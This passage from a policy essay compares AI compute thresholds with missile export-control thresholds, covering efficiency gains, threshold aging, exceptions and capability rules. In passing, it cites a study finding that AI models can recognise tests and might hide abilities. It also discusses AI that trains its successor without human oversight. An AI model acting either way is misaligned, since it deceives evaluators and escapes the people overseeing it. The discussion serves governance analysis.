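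effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If a new method trains an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the efficiency gain is tenfold, and 10^25 FLOP is enough for what used to take 10^26. Anson Ho, who wrote the article, thinks much of the gain has come from better training data, which developers now filter heavily and often generate artificially.

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with only 3 per cent of its training compute. Only a developer with access to the larger model can make this reduction. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, but it does not clearly count the much larger amount used to train the model that generated the data.

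Reinforcement learning can also add a great deal of ability for a given amount of computation. Kaplan thinks it is the main thing a limit on perplexity would miss. A 2025 analysis on Epoch AI's list found that reasoning models, which developers train this way, were as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. The European and Californian thresholds include the computation used for reinforcement learning, but they count every operation equally, however much ability it adds.

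Users can also give the model more computation when they run it, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this improves a system's output, but the training thresholds don't count the extra computation. Barnett thinks governments may have to monitor how people run models if longer reasoning makes them dangerous, but adds that such reasoning might take so much computation that only large, already monitored clusters could do it.

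These substitutes have mattered a lot recently. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

Some AI proposals already limit more than one quantity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numbers. One would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and limit post-training to 10^23 FLOP. Two others combine a ban above 10^27 FLOP with a limit on processing speed. But because the limits in each proposal are separate, a developer could reach every limit at once. South Korea's 2012 sliding scale for missiles was better because it lowered the permitted range as the payload rose.

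To write a sliding scale for AI, regulators would need to know how much of one input makes up for a given loss of another. For missiles, they can estimate this trade-off fairly well with the rocket equation, even from rough figures. No equation for AI is nearly as reliable, and this is the most serious objection to regulating the trade-off. Separate ceilings may be the best regulators can do for now.

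### How quickly a compute threshold ages

Suppose the training compute needed for a given ability falls by the same factor every year. The time until something that took 10^26 FLOP needs only 10^25 is then

years = 1 ÷ log10 (yearly factor)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
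| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 14 months |

Several estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency are close to threefold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about that figure from the falling cost of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis of 231 language models, in which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months.

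Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models that reached the same level and finds reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but calls the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its 60-fold estimate on a subjective weighting of evidence from different ability levels.

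Ho's article of February 2026 is probably the best recent summary, because Ho reviews many of these studies and tries to include post-training. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. On that estimate, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP fits under 10^25 after about one year, though it could take from seven months to 3.3 years. Ho admits that the evidence is poor and that the guess might change from one day to the next.

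Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new model designs and found that the new designs' advantage grew with scale. The switch to the Transformer accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between model size and data accounted for most of the rest. Ho calculates that these results imply a 2.23-fold efficiency improvement a year at 10^23 FLOP, which would lengthen the one-year wait to 2.9 years.

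If that is right, small developers benefit less from new methods than the headline rates suggest, and a compute threshold goes out of date more slowly for them. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

At any given time, developers also differ in how much compute they need to reach the same ability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds differences of up to 61-fold. At that extreme, one company might need slightly more than 10^26 FLOP and another 1.6 × 10^24 for equally capable models. The first model would exceed both the Californian and the European thresholds, and the second would exceed neither. Anthropic's training figures for 2026 suggest that such gaps already exist.

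### Write down the exceptions

Governments will probably want exceptions to AI thresholds for friendly countries, as they did for missiles. The MTCR's confidential exceptions set no standard for later sales, so governments should publish their criteria for AI exceptions and the reasons for each decision.

The US diffusion rule of January 2025 did put its exceptions in writing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as a global licensing system for chips and model parameters, meant to encourage AI development in friendly nations. But *The open weight paradox*, a LessWrong post, points out that the rule's controls on model parameters exempted any model its developer had published, whether or not the recipients were in friendly nations. A company that needed a licence to send the parameters to one foreign buyer could have released them to everybody without one. The post argues that such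 exemptions mattered more than the threshold and made the control largely symbolic.

Publishing criteria has drawbacks. A government can refuse a friendly country more gracefully in private, and public criteria make it easier for a country to comply only on paper and then lobby for approval. For decisions that set a precedent, publishing is still better than the MTCR's practice. For AI, the most useful criterion might be how well a buyer protects chips and model parameters from theft, because a trustworthy government with poor security could still lose them to a hostile one.

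### Let someone change the number

Every MTCR member can veto a change to the annex, so the American proposal for a drone speed limit failed. The United States then reinterpreted the rule on its own. With a workable amendment procedure, the members might at least have kept a common rule.

The argument for a power to update thresholds is even stronger in AI, because they go out of date faster. The Livermore estimate of a first warhead's weight is still reasonable after four decades. If compute requirements fall tenfold a year, a regulator that reviews its threshold annually will find it ten times too high at each review, and one that reviews it quarterly will find it about 1.8 times too high. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also calls for an updating mechanism. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls the general problem of rules that fail to match their purpose "governance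 misspecification" and gives compute thresholds as an example of a proxy at risk of it.

But an official who can tighten a threshold can usually also loosen it. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department raised the processing limit for chips sold to China more than fourfold, and it needed no one's consent to do so. The MTCR's unanimity rule at least prevented members from formally raising the 500 kg and 300 km thresholds.

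It is also unclear which way a compute threshold should move. Heim and Koessler explain that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while evidence that the covered models are harmless is a reason to raise it. Cheaper computing is another reason to raise it, because the threshold would otherwise start to burden small companies. It might help to let an agency lower the threshold itself but require the legislature's approval to raise it. Such a rule suits a threshold for dangerous models better than one that only triggers paperwork.

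### Add a rule about intent or effect

In 1993 the MTCR's members added a rule about the buyer's intentions, which covered light missiles that the range and payload thresholds did not. A similar rule could cover AI models below a compute threshold, provided officials can find out what the user intends.

Part of this rule already exists. In a paper for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann explains that "catch-all" export controls can apply to unlisted software and technology, including AI models, that someone means to use for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military purposes in a country under a UN arms embargo. But officials rarely see a transfer of software, so they have to rely on audits and digital forensics. Brockmann also finds no agreed standard for which other military uses of AI are too dangerous to allow.

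Intent is a weaker test for a general-purpose model than for a missile. A missile has one buyer, and intelligence agencies may know about that buyer's other weapons programmes. A popular model has millions of users, most of them harmless, and a published one has users whom nobody can identify. For these models, a rule about effects seems more practical, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. Officials still have to predict the effects before the harm occurs, which was the difficulty with Ford's suggestion for missiles.

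### Where the comparison fails

The MTCR restricts exports but leaves its members free to build missiles at home, as India did with BrahMos. Export controls on chips work the same way, so the missile evidence applies most directly to them. Thresholds for training compute, by contrast, regulate what companies do in their own country. That difference matters little for a national reporting law, because a government has authority over its own companies.

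MTCR members could manage without inspectors because each was mainly promising not to supply others. Under an international ceiling on AI training, each government would give up something it wanted for itself and would need to know that its rivals had done the same. Barnett's plan therefore has governments move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and verify one another's compliance. That arrangement is much closer to the intrusive treaty that the MTCR's negotiators rejected.

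The remaining similarity is concentrated supply. Missile programmes in the 1980s depended on a few foreign suppliers, and Barnett notes that a small number of factories now make virtually all advanced AI chips. Control over suppliers slowed Brazil's rocket and could slow an AI programme, as long as supply stays concentrated.

AI thresholds also lack a physical basis comparable to the weight of a nuclear warhead. The Livermore estimate of a first warhead's weight ranged from 450 to 1,000 kg, a factor of about two. In *How to Catch a GPU*, the proposed bans on training start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, a factor of 1,000. Some of that spread comes from different views about how much risk to accept, but nobody has found an amount of computation below which a model cannot be dangerous.

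Most proposals instead anchor their thresholds to the current state of the industry, which means the anchor moves as the industry advances. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts compute thresholds by whether they are above, at or below the level of the most advanced models. The 10^24 FLOP limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier at the time.

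Software is also much easier to copy than a missile. China had to build each M-11 and ship it to Pakistan, where American satellites could photograph the crates. Barnett puts the parameters of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. Once a dangerous model exists, no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) similarly concludes from the history of four other technologies that governing physical assets differed in important ways from governing nonphysical ones.

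A copied model is more like a missile factory than a missile, because its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Controls on training therefore apply at the last stage large enough to monitor easily.

AI models are also harder to measure than missiles. A rocket motor produces the same thrust whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI model may behave differently if it detects a test. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a task looked fake or like a trap. A model that can do this might hide an ability or a bad habit, although the study shows only that models can recognise the tests.

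Even when a model performs as well as it can, the measurement can be very uncertain. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for the length of software task that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so few remained that could establish its upper limit. A threshold of 20 hours would have been useless for that model because it falls well inside the interval. By comparison, the French and American figures for the Black Shaheen differed by less than a factor of two.

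AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to the whole family of comparisons, on the grounds that AI is a general-purpose technology and that nuclear analogies emphasize weapons too much and economic benefits too little. The MTCR faced a milder version of this problem with space launchers and surveillance drones. Its founders accepted the drawbacks of controlling launchers, but commercial pressure eventually helped to loosen the American rules on drones. That pressure would be far greater for AI, which is a reason to expect strict thresholds to erode faster. This objection is weaker against thresholds that only require a developer to test and report.

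### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of compute thresholds. They accept that training compute is a crude proxy for risk. It predicts a model's loss, loss predicts its abilities, and abilities predict its risks, but each link is imperfect. They still prefer it for deciding which models to examine. A developer can calculate training compute easily and estimate it before starting, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small companies.

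They recommend that regulators attach only light, reversible duties to crude measurements and save heavier duties for better measurements. A company whose model crossed a compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would then determine most of the safeguards.

The MTCR's problems support this advice. It attached a severe consequence, the presumption of denial, to two crude numbers. When large surveillance drones crossed both thresholds, officials could not treat them more leniently within Category I. If crossing the thresholds had only triggered a closer review, the United States would have had less reason to reinterpret the rule.

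Critics object that the filter misses dangerous models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) observed that some of the largest existing models could already assist harmful activities, yet all fell below the American threshold of 10^26, a figure it calls arbitrary. *Mind the Gap* (2024), on military surveillance and targeting, argues that export controls should focus on training data. This makes sense for a system that picks targets, because a modest model with the right military data may be more dangerous than a much larger one without it.

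*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that compute explains most of the progress at the frontier, where it grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while shared improvements in algorithms added only a factor of 7.5. It also finds that, below the frontier, the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonably good way to find the next record-breaking model but a poor way to keep a known ability scarce.

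Heim and Koessler also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adapt. That looks optimistic if Ho's tenfold estimate is right. Their proposal is still sound as long as regulators lower the threshold often enough and can also examine models below it.

### Thresholds on abilities, developers and uses

A capability threshold measures something closer to the danger. Developers have written many, but most lack numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" in making a biological weapon identifies a real worry but is too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Anthropic's framework a score of only 25 per cent for defining its thresholds quantitatively. It rates the threshold for a dramatic speed-up in AI research as fairly precise, but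 finds no explanation of how the company would measure that speed-up.

Timing is another difficulty. A missile designer can calculate range before building anything. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. If a model might be dangerous even before release, testing it after training could be too late. Capability thresholds therefore work better as a second stage after compute thresholds than as a replacement for them.

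Regulators could also apply duties to developers instead of models. A good argument for this is that companies differ widely in efficiency, and a very efficient developer might keep every model below a compute threshold. Regulating the company would also cover models that it uses internally and never releases. California's revenue test partly does this, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk from each company as a whole.

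Revenue is a poor proxy. A well-funded new laboratory may have thousands of chips before it sells anything, and a large software company may do no frontier research despite high sales. Spending on AI research and development would probably be a better measure. A regulator can judge an AI developer more easily than an exporter can judge a missile buyer, because the regulator can inspect a company in its own country, whereas the exporter has to predict how a foreign government will behave over decades.

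The last option is to ban certain uses whatever the model's size or score. One candidate is using AI to design and train its successor without human control. The MTCR offers a precedent in its ban on exporting Category I production facilities, which rests on the idea that creating a new supplier is worse than supplying one more missile.

Barnett makes a similar argument for restraining AI that can automate AI research. Running such a system could produce more efficient training methods, which would erode every compute threshold at once, and restrictions on human researchers would no longer slow this down. Barnett adds that companies may be especially tempted to build these systems because their danger is less obvious than a weapon's. Kaplan, whose company might build such a system, also writes that developers must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight.

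A ban of this kind has no numerical threshold that could become outdated, but companies could still design around it. If the rule prohibited only full automation, a company could keep one employee to approve each step, just as a missile maker keeps a missile's range to 290 km. The law would have to specify what that person must understand, how long they have to review a decision and whether they can stop the training run. Inspectors would need access to the company's internal records to check whether the review was real.
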